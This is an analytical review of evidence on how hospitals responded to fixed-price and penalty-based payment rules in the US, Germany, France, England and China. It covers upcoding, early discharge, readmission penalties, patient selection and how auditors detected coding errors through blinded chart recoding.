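Unadjusted readmission rates did fall between 2006 and 2014, from 18.9 to 16.0 percent for heart attacks, from 23.0 to 21.4 percent for heart failure and from 17.4 to 16.5 percent for pneumonia, according to Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality*. But the penalty was based on adjusted rates, which were affected by how hospitals coded diagnoses. In 2018 Andrew Ibrahim and his colleagues attributed 63 percent of the reported reduction to this coding, according to the University of Michigan's *Hospital readmission reduction*. The number of secondary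 diagnoses rose by 39 percent at hospitals in the program and by 20 percent at hospitals outside it.

A change in Medicare's electronic claim format could explain what looks like another case of DRG creep. In 2019, Ody, Msall and colleagues pointed out in *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare’s Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions* that the format had changed at about the same time. The new format had room for 25 diagnoses, up from nine or ten. In November 2010, 81 percent of stays listed nine or ten diagnoses. In January 2011, when most hospitals switched, 70 percent listed eleven or more. Patients covered by the program tended to have more illnesses, so the extra room raised their recorded sickness most.

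When Ody and colleagues recalculated the rates using only the first nine diagnoses throughout, the acceleration in the decline after the program's announcement shrank by 48 percent, from 1.04 to 0.54 percentage points a year. They did not consider this gaming. Medicare predicts readmissions largely from diagnoses recorded in the year before the stay, so a hospital would have had to start exaggerating long before the patient arrived with a heart attack. The hospitals had only filled in a longer form, but a suspicious investigator with only the claims could easily have accused thousands of them of manipulating the measure.

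The penalty may not have caused the rest of the decline either. In percentage terms, readmissions fell about as much for conditions and hospitals that the program did not cover. Ody and colleagues concluded that the program either had no effect on readmissions or reduced them everywhere, by about half as much as earlier studies had suggested.

Gupta (2021), in *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals*, compared hospitals with stronger and weaker incentives to avoid the penalty and reached a more favorable conclusion. Gupta estimated that hospitals' responses to the penalty accounted for two thirds of the fall in readmissions. The study attributed about half of the decrease to better care and the remainder to hospitals admitting returning patients more selectively, as critics had feared.

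*Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Reduce Readmissions?* (Ziedan and Kaestner, 2021) found little effect. The penalty is zero until a hospital exceeds its expected rate and then grows with each additional readmission. If hospitals were responding, the pattern of readmissions across hospitals should change at the point where the penalty starts, and it hardly did. This method depends on hospitals near that point, so it could miss a change that every hospital made in advance. But *Association between Medicare’s Hospital Readmission Reduction Program and readmission rates across hospitals* used a different comparison and found that hospitals that depended more on Medicare patients, and so had more to lose, did not reduce readmissions any more than the others.

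These null results are plausible because hospitals had few good ways to respond. Ziedan and Kaestner cite an estimate that only 11 percent of readmissions are preventable, and staff can't reliably tell in advance which ones. About two thirds of readmissions within 30 days happen after the first week, when they depend more on the patient's behavior and on other providers. Fifty-three percent of hospitals were penalized in each of the program's first five years, and a hospital that expects a penalty whatever it does has little reason to change. The program's effect was probably modest, though Gupta's result makes it hard to say there was none.

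The link between penalties and quality may have weakened since. The program counted only patients in traditional Medicare, while the share of people in private Medicare Advantage plans grew from 19 percent in 2007 to 54 percent in 2025. People who choose those plans tend to be healthier, partly in ways that claims don't show. *Hospital Readmission Reduction Program Penalties for Hospitals With High Medicare Advantage Penetration* raises the concern that hospitals in areas where these plans are common could face distorted penalties, because their remaining patients are sicker than their claims show.

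### Did the penalty cost lives?

If hospitals avoided penalties by turning away people who needed a bed, some of those people may have died. Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, examined 8.3 million stays between 2005 and 2015, divided into four periods. These are the changes in deaths within 30 days of discharge, in percentage points from one period to the next:

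| | Before the program | After the announcement | After penalties began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | +0.27 | +0.49 | +0.52 |
| Pneumonia | +0.04 | +0.26 | +0.44 |

Deaths after heart attacks fell slightly once Congress had announced the program. For the other two conditions, deaths rose, mainly among patients who did not return to the hospital. This could have happened because hospitals refused to readmit them, or because more very ill patients chose to die at home.

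Khera and colleagues looked for changes in the monthly trend of deaths after discharge and found none that they could distinguish from chance. The two studies' heart failure results are closer than their conclusions suggest, because the monthly rise also steepened after the announcement in Khera and colleagues' data, from 0.004 to 0.010 percentage points. For pneumonia, their trend flattened after the announcement, while Wadhera and colleagues' rose.

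Wadhera and colleagues also counted deaths within 45 days of admission, a measure that doesn't depend on when patients were discharged. The penalties brought no significant increase in these deaths for any of the three conditions. Gupta found that heart-attack mortality fell in response to the penalty. The case that the program killed people is therefore weak, although a small number of wrongly refused patients could have died without noticeably changing these totals.

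### Newborns' weights and other German evidence

Germany provides the plainest example of false recording. Since 2003, hospitals there have received more for premature babies whose birth weight is below certain thresholds. A baby's weight isn't a matter of judgment, as a diagnosis of anemia can be, and there is no natural reason for more babies to weigh just under 1,500 grams than just over. Yet recorded weights bunch just below the payment thresholds, a pattern that *Price and Income Effects of Hospital Reimbursements* (Bäuml, Dette and Pollmann, 2021) calls biologically implausible.

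Jürges and Köberlein, who published the main study of these weights in 2015, estimated that hospitals had moved at least 12,000 babies into lower weight classes and gained more than €100 million. Hospitals did this more where the payment jumped more, and for babies who would need costlier treatment than their weight suggested. Some of the staff who recorded wrong weights may therefore have thought they were correcting an unfair price.

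Most prices have no such thresholds. Bäuml and colleagues studied the whole range of hospital care, using all of the more than 160 million hospital admissions in Germany from 2005 to 2016. German prices follow average costs from two years earlier. If an operation happened to be expensive in 2010, its price goes up in 2012, even if the cost has fallen again by then. The resulting price changes have little to do with patients' current needs.

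When the price of one DRG rose by 10 percent, hospital departments treated about 2 percent more patients in it. When a department's income rose by 10 percent but the DRG's price didn't change, the department treated about 1.5 percent fewer patients in that DRG. Raising every price by 10 percent led to a little over 1 percent more patients overall. Relabeling can't explain the overall increase, because moving a patient from one DRG to another doesn't change a department's total. Bäuml and colleagues found mild evidence that deaths and hospital-acquired infections also increased, perhaps because the same number of nurses and doctors had more patients to look after.

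The German result differs from Dafny's finding that US hospitals changed their codes but not their admissions when prices rose, but it is closer to that of a later American study. The 2007 reform that sorted Medicare patients by severity raised average payments at hospitals that already had very sick patients and lowered them elsewhere. Gross, Sacarny and colleagues found in *Regulated Revenues and Hospital Behavior* (2021) that a hospital whose payment rates rose by 1 percent treated about 1 percent more Medicare patients. It also hired more nurses and shortened stays, but the effects on quality were unclear.

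The American response may be larger than the German one partly because better-paid hospitals drew patients from their neighbors. Bäuml and colleagues counted patients by where they lived to check for this, and the total still rose. Gross and colleagues' estimate also complicates the readmissions debate. It implies that a hospital with the maximum 3 percent penalty would admit about 3 percent fewer patients because each one had become less profitable, even if care did not improve.

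### France, England and China

In 2009, France expanded its price list from about 800 groups to 2,200, with up to four levels of severity. Payers add groups to make prices fairer, but this also gives hospitals more chances to move a patient into a better-paid group. Milcent (2016), in *Upcoding and heterogeneity in hospitals’ response*, could compare stays from before and after the change because the national agency had also run its new sorting program on old stays. Changes in the program therefore could not affect the comparison. The probability that a hospital coded a stay as non-severe fell by about 2.1 percent, with no matching change in care. For-profit hospitals responded most. Since France fixes its total hospital budget in advance, their gain came out of the budgets of public hospitals, especially those that do no research.

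England's version, called Payment by Results, had milder effects. England introduced fixed national prices in stages from 2003, and Scotland did not. Farrar and colleagues (2009) compared hospitals under the new prices with Scottish hospitals and with English ones that had not yet switched. Stays shortened and day surgery grew faster where the new prices applied, but deaths and emergency readmissions after hip fracture hardly changed. This is quite close to the RAND-UCLA result on mortality. The study did not measure whether patients were stable when they left, so it can't show whether England repeated that part of the American experience. *Challenges and Adverse Outcomes of Implementing Reimbursement Mechanisms* (Barouni, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2020) reports that patients with pelvic fractures stayed longer, so there was at least one exception to the shorter stays.

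In China, six Beijing hospitals began a trial of DRG payment in late 2011. Jian and colleagues compared them with eight hospitals that still charged for each service. Spending per admission fell by 6.2 percent and readmissions did not rise. But the six hospitals kept charging for each service when patients were older and had more complications. If a hospital can choose which patients the fixed price applies to, it will tend to leave out those it would lose money on, and the savings will look larger than they are. China has since extended DRG payment far beyond Beijing, and results from six hospitals in the capital are weak evidence of what happened in poorer cities.

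The international literature can make the harms look more uniform than they are. Barouni and colleagues reviewed 36 studies, and all 11 that examined early discharge found an increase. However, 31 of the 36 came from the United States and 28 dated from 1990 or before, so the review mostly repeats evidence about the 1983 change. The reviewers also searched for words such as "problem" and "weakness" and excluded studies that reported only benefits. Even so, the four studies of mortality had mixed results. Deaths rose in one, fell in two and did not change in the other, and none found a significant link to the payment method.

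### What makes a rule easy to game

The best predictor of gaming, meaning behaviour that raises the payment without improving care, is a large jump in payment for a small change in what the hospital does. Keeping a patient one more day or changing a recorded birth weight by a few grams could bring in thousands of dollars or euros. The German price changes, by contrast, were gradual, and a 10 percent price increase raised the number of patients by only about 2 percent.

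Gaming also depends on how easily the hospital controls what the payer counts. In the long-term care hospitals, the spike was sharpest for patients going home. It was smaller for those going to a nursing facility or another hospital, where new staff would examine them on arrival. Hospitals have much less control over whether a patient returns within 30 days, and they also wait longer for the reward. The 2017 penalties depended on readmissions between July 2012 and June 2015.

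Hospitals responded differently to the same rule depending on who ran them. For-profit long-term care hospitals discharged 9.2 times as many ventilator patients on the threshold day as on the day before, and nonprofit ones discharged 4.6 times as many. When one of the two big chains bought a hospital, that ratio rose from 8.7 to 15.1. According to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation that Eliason and colleagues cite, staff brought printouts of each patient's threshold date to meetings about treatment, and bonuses depended partly on how many patients left near that date. Across all hospitals, the ratio rose from 2.2 in 2004 to 7.3 in 2013. Hospitals may have needed time to learn the rule, so an evaluation in the first year or two would have underestimated the problem.

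The payer can reduce this kind of gaming by removing the jump. Einav and colleagues calculated that a smoother schedule could lower Medicare's payments by 4.5 percent and still leave the hospitals with 5.1 percent more profit, because the hospitals would no longer spend money on days that patients didn't need. Eliason and colleagues simulated a return to paying costs plus 5 percent. The spike disappeared, but hospitals kept patients even longer than they do under the threshold, since every extra day earned a profit.

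## Which dimensions of care gave way first?

The fixed price Medicare introduced in 1983 did not jump when a stay reached a certain length, and it carried no penalty for readmissions. Hospitals could save money by cutting almost any part of a stay, so what they chose to cut is informative. They shortened stays first, and at about the same time began to describe their patients as sicker. By 1985–86, more patients were also leaving in unstable condition, and hip-fracture patients in at least some hospitals were getting less physical therapy. But care inside the hospital improved, and so did survival over the first month.

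The table orders the dimensions roughly by how clearly each moved in the direction that saved or earned the hospital money. Figures from a single hospital compare 1981–83 with 1984–85. The others compare 1981–82 with 1985–86 unless the row gives other years.

| Dimension | Change by 1985–86 | Did Medicare's claims show it? | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported diagnoses | Case-mix index up 8.4% from 1981 to 1984, then about 3% a year | Yes, but not whether patients were sicker | Medicare |
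| Days in hospital | Down 24% | Yes | Patients who needed the days, and whoever looked after them next |
| Therapy | Down by half for hip fractures at one hospital | Partly: charges, but not what the patient could do | Patients, and nursing homes that took over the work |
| Stability at discharge | Unstable discharges up 3 points | No | Patients and families |
| Later nursing-home residence | Prolonged stays up 1 point, and far more at one hospital | Only stays that Medicare paid for | Patients, families and Medicaid |
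| Readmission | No clear change | Yes | Nobody, on average |
| In-hospital process of care | Better | No | Nobody, on average |
| Death within 30 days | Down 1.1 points, adjusted for sickness | The date of death, but not how sick the patient had been | Nobody, on average |

Medicare's own files lacked the data needed for this table's rows on stability and process. For those rows, the RAND-UCLA papers, which Davies, Allen and colleagues collected in *A Summary of the Effects of DRG-Based Prospective Payment System* (1990), drew on medical charts.

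### What moved early, and what kept moving

Hospitals shortened nearly every kind of stay between 1983 and 1985 and then mostly stopped. Of the DRGs that Latta and Helbing list, only about a tenth had a longer average stay in 1985 than in 1983, but about half had a longer one in 1988 than in 1985.

Reported diagnoses kept shifting toward higher-paying categories. The national case-mix index rose from 1.1389 in 1984 to 1.1739 in 1985 and 1.2066 in 1986. At the 1985 urban amount, the rise over those two years was worth about $200 a stay, though some of it reflected patients who really were sicker. It is not surprising that the two trends differed, since coders can often find another diagnosis to record even when stays can't get much shorter.

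Medicare itself caused some of the recoding. In 1983 hospitals put 150,035 stays into DRG 467, a vague group for "other factors influencing health status". Medicare considered only about 50 of the group's nearly 450 diagnoses suitable as the main reason for a stay, so it programmed GROUPER to reject the others. It also cut the group's weight. By 1988 the group had 5,365 stays, and the other cases had moved to groups that generally paid better.

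Hospitals cut laboratory tests and X-rays sharply in the first year, but by 1985 their use had almost returned to its old level. An evaluator who looked only at 1984 would have put tests near the top of the table.

Decent evidence suggests that length of stay and recorded diagnoses changed first, but very little shows the order in which the other dimensions changed. The RAND-UCLA team had no patients from 1983 or 1984, so therapy may have declined before stability, or both may have declined in the same month.

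### How firm the other rows are

The evidence in the therapy row comes from very few people. *Effects of Medicare's Hospital Prospective Payment System (PPS) on Disabled Medicare Beneficiaries* (Liu and Manton, 1988) summarizes the first of the two hip-fracture studies by Fitzgerald and colleagues, which compared 47 patients before PPS with 23 afterward at a public hospital in Indianapolis that mainly served the poor. The average stay fell from 16.6 to 10.3 days, and the average number of therapy sessions fell from 9.7 to 4.9. Most of the lost days came between the start of therapy and discharge. The hospital still operated on patients and cared for them in the first days after surgery, but it cut back the therapy that helped them learn to walk again.

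Six months later, 39 percent of the Indianapolis patients (about nine of 23) were in a nursing home, compared with 13 percent (about six of 47) before PPS. The data are compatible with a true increase of about 4 to nearly 50 percentage points, and Fitzgerald's team thought that differences in patients' other illnesses, or in the local nursing homes, might explain part of the increase. In the much larger RAND-UCLA sample, Draper and colleagues found a slight increase in discharges to nursing facilities that was not statistically significant.

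In Medicare's own bills, however, the share of hospital stays followed by a stay in a skilled nursing facility fell from 5.2 to 4.7 percent among the disabled people whom Liu and Manton studied. Medicare pays only for limited periods of skilled nursing care. When a patient stays for months because she can't walk, she pays for it herself until her savings run out, and then Medicaid pays. A payer that looked only at its own bills would have concluded that nursing homes were no busier than before.

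Readmissions are easy to count, and most early studies found that they did not rise. In a 5 percent sample of Medicare's hospital patients, Henry Krakauer found that the share with no readmission increased slightly, from 65.0 percent in 1983 to 67.3 percent in 1985. Cutler found a rising trend in readmissions but attributed the trend to accounting.

The row on deaths shows how misleading unadjusted claims can be. Conklin and Houchens, in another study that Liu and Manton review, found that unadjusted 30-day mortality rose by 9.3 percent between 1984 and 1985. They attributed the whole increase to sicker patients. That is plausible, because hospitals were admitting fewer people and most of the patients who stopped coming had been mild cases. But the adjustment relied partly on the illnesses that hospitals recorded, so some of the extra sickness used to explain the deaths may not have been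 real. The RAND-UCLA figure in the table avoids this problem because it uses patients' charts.

It is unclear how much of this PPS caused. In *Effects of the Medicare Prospective Payment System on Hospital Cost Containment*, Sloan, Morrisey and Valvona cite considerable evidence that lengths of stay and the use of tests and other ancillary services changed about as much for patients outside Medicare. They suggest that a hospital may find it hard to manage Medicare patients one way and everyone else another. If so, PPS changed the care of people it didn't pay for, and comparing the two groups would hide its effect. Hospitals may also have been becoming thriftier for other reasons. PPS began almost everywhere at once, so there is no group of unaffected hospitals that could settle the question.

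### Which patients lost the most

An average can stay flat while some patients do much worse. Liu and Manton checked whether this had happened among disabled people over 65 who lived outside institutions. They used surveys of about 6,000 such people in 1982 and again in 1984, linked to a year of Medicare bills from before fixed-price payment began and a year from after.

Hospitals shortened some of these people's stays more than others. The average fell from 10.8 to 8.2 days for the mildly disabled but barely changed for those with heart and lung problems (10.5 days before, 10.6 after). This looks more like physicians choosing the patients who could most safely leave early than like indiscriminate cutting. Outcomes did not get noticeably worse. Patients returned to the hospital after 39.3 percent of stays before PPS and 38.4 percent afterward. They died during the year of observation after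 12.1 percent of stays before PPS and 12.5 percent afterward.

The share of these patients' hospital stays followed by home health care rose from 12.6 to 15.6 percent. Home health care without an earlier hospital stay grew much more, from 13.6 to 21.5 percent, so the service was expanding anyway. The rise after hospital stays doesn't by itself show that nurses were finishing at home what the hospital had begun.

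Nursing-home residents did worse, at least in Wisconsin. Mark Sager and his colleagues found that hospitalization rates for the state's elderly Medicaid patients in nursing homes rose by 72 percent in the first year of PPS, while their average stay fell by 26 percent. For elderly Medicaid patients living elsewhere, hospitalizations fell by 7 percent and stays by 13 percent. Hospitals may have sent nursing-home residents back too early, or physicians may have split one stay into two. Either would be easier when the patient had a staffed bed to return to. Deaths in nursing homes also rose by 26 percent between 1982 and 1985, but that rise had begun before PPS, and the overall death rate of the state's elderly hardly changed.

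Another group of patients dropped out of the statistics. When Newhouse and Byrne counted all Medicare hospital patients, instead of only those in ordinary short-stay hospitals, they found that the average stay had risen between 1981 and 1984 and was below its 1981 level only in 1985. The share of patients who stayed more than 60 days had grown markedly, and the data were consistent with these patients being transferred to hospitals and units exempt from PPS.

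It takes very few transfers to do this. Suppose that of 100 patients, 98 stay for 9 days and two stay for 70, for an average of 10.2 days. The hospital then moves those two to an exempt hospital, and each ends up spending a total of 100 days in hospital care. The average at the ordinary hospital falls 12 percent, to 9.0 days, although nobody has gone home sooner. The average for all 100 patients across both hospitals rises to 10.8 days.

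This can't explain all of the drop in length of stay. In Indianapolis, Fitzgerald's team excluded patients who had extended stays before PPS and got similar results. But some of the savings the ordinary hospitals reported were costs Medicare kept paying elsewhere.

### Skimping on costly patients, or not admitting them

Under a fixed price, the patients who lose a hospital the most money are the costliest ones in each DRG. Meltzer and Chung (2002), in *Effects of Competition Under Prospective Payment on Hospital Costs*, model a hospital that must give each patient basic care, which costs more for sicker patients, and can add extra quality to attract more patients of the same kind. It chooses the extra quality q to maximize

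D(q) × [P − c(s) − c(q)]

Here P is the fixed price, c(s) is the cost of basic care for a patient of severity s, c(q) is the cost of the extras, and D(q) is the number of such patients who come. The more severe the illness, the less the hospital earns from each additional patient, and the less it spends to attract one.

As an invented example, suppose P is $5,000 and the number of patients grows with the square root of spending on extras. The hospital then does best to spend a third of what is left of P after basic care. A patient whose basic care costs $2,000 gets $1,000 in extras, and one whose basic care costs $4,400 gets $200. A patient whose basic care costs $5,500 gets none, because the hospital would prefer her to go elsewhere.

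Meltzer and Chung tested the idea on Californian hospital stays from 1983 and 1993 in the twelve largest DRGs. Before PPS, hospitals with more competition had higher costs than those with less. Afterward they had lower costs, and the difference was largest among the most expensive patients over 65. Their earlier work had found that hospitals selectively cut spending on the costliest elderly patients, even though spending on them had previously grown fastest.

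The pattern fits the model, but Meltzer and Chung say they can't prove PPS caused it. California's Medicaid program began bargaining with hospitals over daily rates the same year, and by 1988 more than a quarter of Californians belonged to health maintenance organizations, which also pressed hospitals to cut costs. Spending less on the costliest patients did not necessarily worsen their care, since their stays may have contained the most waste. A comparison that ends in 1993 also can't show which dimension of care gave way first. It does suggest that the losses were concentrated among patients whose losses a national average would hide.

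A hospital can also avoid such patients entirely. The table wouldn't show this, because it covers only admitted patients. Joseph Newhouse found in a 1989 paper, cited by Meltzer and Chung, that hospitals were no more likely to transfer patients in unprofitable DRGs than other patients. But those patients were more likely to end up in "hospitals of last resort", which can't turn people away. If other hospitals avoided them, they did so before admission, when there was no claim to examine.

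Savva, Debo and Shumsky, in *Hospital Reimbursement in the Presence of Cherry Picking and Upcoding*, collect later evidence of cherry picking. Specialized heart hospitals, for instance, admit the easier cases, and a natural experiment found that paying physicians according to a patient's profitability contributes to the problem. Medicare has usually responded by dividing DRGs more finely, so that hospitals are paid more for costly patients. The number of groups rose by 63 percent between 1983 and 2020. Concussion went from two groups to three, and its highest price rose from 33 percent to 64 percent above its lowest.

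In Savva and colleagues' model, finer payment groups reduce patient selection but don't end it, even when every patient in a group costs the same. Some hospitals still drop the complex patients and invest less in efficiency, while the rest treat everyone. The hospitals that drop patients save more on that investment than they lose on treatment.

Upcoding makes things worse because it can lower the payment for patients who really are complex. Suppose complex patients cost $8,000 and simple ones $4,000, and Medicare pays hospitals the average cost of each group. If hospitals relabel simple patients until they make up a quarter of the complex group, the group's average cost falls to $7,000. Once Medicare resets its price to match, a hospital loses $1,000 on every patient who really is complex, and has a reason to avoid such patients. Medicare pays for inflated diagnoses at first, as the table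 shows, but after the reset some of the harm can fall on the sickest patients.

Savva and colleagues propose a bonus for hospitals that treat more patients in a DRG than expected and a penalty for those that treat fewer. In their model, any such penalty leads hospitals to turn away fewer patients.

### Why these parts of care?

Immediate financial gain explains only some of these changes. Hospitals saved money by cutting days and therapy, and patients were less stable when they left because they had had less time to recover. Recording an extra diagnosis brought in money just as quickly. But nurses' checks and physicians' examinations improved, even though cutting them would have saved money as immediately as cutting therapy. Some of that care probably paid for itself by preventing complications. Readmissions don't fit the explanation either, because each one brought a second payment, so a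 hospital that cared only about money would have welcomed a rise.

Whether Medicare could see a dimension of care only partly explains whether hospitals cut it. Length of stay fell by 24 percent even though it is on every claim, and the process of care, which claims don't show, got better. Invisibility explains the decline in patients' stability well, but it explains the decline in physical therapy only partly, since a claim shows the charges for therapy but not whether the patient can walk. Medicare recorded the days patients stayed but paid nothing extra for them, so hospitals shortened stays. Recording a dimension protects patients only if someone acts on the record, so a dimension counts as unmeasured here if it doesn't affect the reward, even if it is recorded.

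This test is somewhat biased against the idea that hospitals neglected whatever was missing from the payment claim, though. If that idea is right, the biggest losses should be in things like pain, the ability to wash and dress, and the work that fell to husbands and daughters. The table has no rows for these because the studies behind it did not report how they changed. The surveys that Liu and Manton used recorded which everyday activities disabled people needed help with in 1982 and 1984, but they used the answers to compare similar patients, not to find out whether shorter stays had left people less able to look after themselves.

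The explanation that fits the most rows is that hospitals cut care where the harm would appear later and outside the hospital. A patient who misses therapy can spend months in a nursing home, and one discharged with a fever can become seriously ill at home. Bad nursing causes problems on the ward, where the staff see them and the hospital pays for the extra days. This explanation can therefore account for both the improvement in process and the decline in stability. It doesn't explain the changes in diagnoses, which harmed no patient directly, and readmissions fit it less well. If early discharge did much harm after patients went home, more of them should have returned to the hospital, but there is little sign that they did, except in the Wisconsin nursing homes.

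That leaves professional norms. Few physicians would let a patient die to save the hospital money, and most would be uneasy about skipping an examination, but adding an accurate diagnosis to a claim offends nobody. The right day to go home was a matter of opinion. Norms therefore explain the top and bottom of the table quite well. Stability is harder, because sending a confused woman home to an empty house is surely against most clinicians' standards, and it happened more often. (The physicians who reviewed the charts did consider many of the unstable discharges acceptable.)

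It is also too easy to call a norm weak after seeing it give way. A fairer test wouldn't depend on the response to PPS, and could instead use how much practice varied from place to place. Discharge norms look weak by that measure, since the share of hip-fracture patients who went to a nursing home varied enormously between hospitals and regions. They may be weak for the same reason that harm is hard to see after discharge. A surgeon who never learns what happened to a patient in the nursing home has little chance to find out that the patient left the hospital too soon.

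## How did auditors find out?

Auditors found upcoding by having experts recode hospital charts and checking whether the original errors favored the hospital or Medicare. They could use existing records, since hospitals kept the charts and Medicare had the claims. Early discharge took longer to find because Medicare had no record of patients' condition when they left.

### Seven thousand charts, coded again

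The HHS Office of Inspector General published the first national study of coding under PPS in February 1988. It used *blinded recoding*, an audit in which experts code a medical record again without seeing the hospital's codes. The auditors went through these steps:

1. They sorted hospitals into three sizes and drew 80 at random from each. One hospital left Medicare before they collected its records, so 239 remained.
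2. From each hospital they drew 30 Medicare stays that ended between October 1984 and March 1985, or all of them if there were fewer. In mid-1986 they asked for the charts, with subpoenas for a few reluctant hospitals, and received 7,050 of the 7,076 they wanted.
3. Clerks taped over the hospital's codes. A trained coder then read each chart and chose new codes, which the GROUPER program turned into a DRG.
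4. If this DRG differed from the one Medicare had paid for, a physician who had not seen the codes either reviewed the chart. A committee of physicians settled the hardest cases.
5. A different coder repeated the work blind on 5 percent of the charts, to check that it was consistent.

The tape matters because a chart often supports more than one answer, and a reviewer who sees the hospital's answer first may simply accept it.

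The hospitals' codes had produced the wrong DRG in 1,374 stays, or 20.8 percent after weighting for the number of hospitals of each size. The coders had instructions to overlook marginal problems and honest differences of judgment, so this figure should include few borderline cases. Because small hospitals made the most errors but treat relatively few patients, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *National DRG Validation Study Update* (1992) later reweighted the sample and got 18.4 percent.

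### Honest mistakes should go both ways

The error rate is weak evidence that hospitals were responding to the new prices. Studies from before PPS had found even more errors, and many errors had ordinary causes, such as a coder working from memory or misreading a physician's "empyema" as "emphysema". Hospitals with fewer than 100 beds got 23.6 percent of DRGs wrong, compared with less than 17 percent at the largest hospitals, possibly because the small hospitals had fewer experienced coders.

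The direction of the errors says more about incentives. A careless clerk should undercharge Medicare about as often as overcharge it, but 61.7 percent of the errors had raised the hospital's payment. If each error were a coin toss, the standard error of that share would be

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,374) = 0.0135, or 1.35 percentage points

and the result would be

(61.7 − 50) / 1.35 = 8.7 standard errors

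from an even split. Chance practically never produces a gap that large. The calculation treats the errors as independent, which they aren't quite, because one badly trained coder can repeat the same mistake on many charts. But even if this doubled the standard error, the gap would still be more than four standard errors.

The earlier studies are the best support for the coin-toss assumption. Before DRGs affected payment, errors had either gone both ways about equally or leaned slightly toward underpaying the hospital. Small hospitals made more errors than large ones, but their errors were no more likely to be in their favor. That makes sense if the error rate depends mostly on skill and the direction depends on an incentive that all the hospitals shared.

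About 848 of the errors (61.7 percent) favored the hospital and 526 favored Medicare. If honest mistakes account for 526 in each direction, about 322 errors in the hospital's favor are left over, or fewer than one chart in 20, so most of the wrong DRGs were probably honest mistakes.

The auditors then looked more closely at diagnoses with high error rates. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that 40.5 percent of bills for septicemia, a bloodstream infection, belonged in another DRG. The office's *DRG 154* (1989) found an error rate of 20 percent in a small sample of major operations on the stomach and nearby organs, and every error led to an overpayment to the hospital.

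That last result looks damning, but the coin-toss comparison doesn't work here. DRG 154 had the highest weight of any surgical group for digestive diseases, so a stay that didn't belong in it almost had to belong somewhere cheaper. Hospitals that had mistakenly billed such an operation at a lower price were not in the sample. The test of direction needs a sample of all stays, as in the national study. (The overpayment was real all the same. The auditors put it at $51.0 million in fiscal year 1987, out of $381.4 million that Medicare paid for this DRG.)

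### Did hospitals do it on purpose?

The technical volume of the HHS Office of Inspector General's *National DRG Validation Study Update* describes the 1985 result as intentional gaming, but the original study did not examine motive.

A hospital could produce the same imbalance without anyone reporting a diagnosis they believed to be false. Suppose its coders make 1,000 honest errors, 500 in the hospital's favor and 500 against it. The billing office double-checks any claim that pays less than expected, and corrects 190 of the errors against the hospital. Of the remaining 810 errors, 500 (61.7 percent) favor the hospital, so Medicare overpays.

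The causes of the errors don't show whether they were deliberate. The physician's choice of diagnosis or procedure accounted for 48 percent of them, the order of the diagnoses for 27 percent, and the choice of code for 12 percent. If a patient with chronic lung disease comes in with acute bronchitis, listing the bronchitis first, as the principal diagnosis, gives a payment weight of 0.7996, while listing the lung disease first gives 1.0412. At the 1985 urban amount, wrongly listing the lung disease first earns the hospital an extra $718, although the patient has both illnesses.

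### An overpayment of 1.3 percent or 1.9 percent?

The Inspector General's reports give two different measures of the overpayment. The 1.3 percent figure is the share of money that Medicare overpaid the hospitals in the sample, which was $294,000 out of $22 million, or about $42 a stay.

The 1.9 percent comes from the case-mix index. Correcting the codes lowered the index by 0.0194, according to the technical volume of the HHS Office of Inspector General's update. In the original study, correction lowered it from 1.0878 to 1.0720, a drop of only 0.0158. The update probably used the reweighted sample, as it did for the error rate.

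Both reports also project a nationwide overpayment of $308 million. That is 1.1 percent of the $27 billion the original study gives for the year's payments, so it matches neither percentage. The 1.3 percent figure is the better measure of the money Medicare lost, because it comes directly from payments. The difference is within the margin of error. The drop of 0.0194 has a standard error of 0.0060, so the data are compatible with a true drop of about 0.008 to 0.031.

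### What a second coder misses

Blinded recoding checks whether the claim matches the chart, so it catches a false code only if the chart doesn't support it. The HHS Office of Inspector General gives the example of a patient with a principal diagnosis of acute pancreatitis whose chart shows no pain, normal laboratory results and no pain medication. A reviewer would doubt that diagnosis, but might have accepted it if the physician had recorded a complaint of pain and ordered a painkiller.

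Recoding also fails to detect practices that the rules permit. A hospital makes no error when it picks the better-paid of two equally valid principal diagnoses. A coder would not object, either, if the patient had not needed to be in the hospital.

The audit's accuracy also depends on its coders. Medicare already paid local review organizations to check charts, and the HHS Office of Inspector General compared their coding of some of the same stays with its own. The local reviewers had coded 78.1 percent of these stays correctly, while Medicare had paid 81.8 percent correctly. When the reviewers changed a DRG, they were wrong 90.5 percent of the time. These figures assume the Inspector General's national audit was correct, which is reasonable because it used blinding, second coders and physicians, but some of the disagreements were probably judgment calls.

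A check aimed at one known trick can miss nearly all other errors. Starting in 1987, Medicare's contractors compared a sample of claims for open biopsies with the surgeons' reports. The HHS Office of Inspector General calculated that this check would catch less than 1 percent of the errors in DRG 154. Most of those errors came from hospital coders who assigned the wrong code to a procedure the physician had described correctly.

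Nurses and physicians also read the charts from the national study to judge the quality of care. This kind of review can find a missed test or a fever on the morning of discharge, which a coder has no reason to look for. It misses anything the staff didn't write down and anything that happened after the patient left.

### Signs of upcoding in the claims

Reading charts is slow and expensive, so auditors and researchers also look for suspicious patterns in claims. The results depend heavily on the method, which is partly why estimates of the cost of upcoding vary widely, according to Joiner, Lin and Pantano (2024) in *Upcoding in medicare*.

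Auditors can compare diagnoses with treatments, as the insurers did when they found more anemia codes without more transfusions. This works only for illnesses with a usual treatment that appears on the claim. Crawford and Petela (2022), in *Applications of Machine Learning to the Identification of Anomalous ER Claims*, automated a related comparison for emergency rooms, which bill each visit at one of five levels of severity. They sorted 1,951 diagnoses into ten clusters and looked for visits with an unusually high level for their cluster. Free-standing emergency rooms had more of these than hospitals did, which could reflect upcoding or sicker patients within each cluster. The comparison would also miss an emergency room that exaggerated both the diagnosis and the level.

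Another warning sign is severity that rises while stays get shorter, because sicker patients usually stay longer. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Trend Toward More Expensive Inpatient Hospital Stays in Medicare Emerged Before COVID-19* (2021) found that the number of stays at the highest severity level rose by almost 20 percent between fiscal years 2014 and 2019, while their average length fell from 6.9 to 6.4 days. Stays at the lower levels also got shorter, by 0.3 to 0.4 days, but the average for all stays fell by only about 0.1 days.

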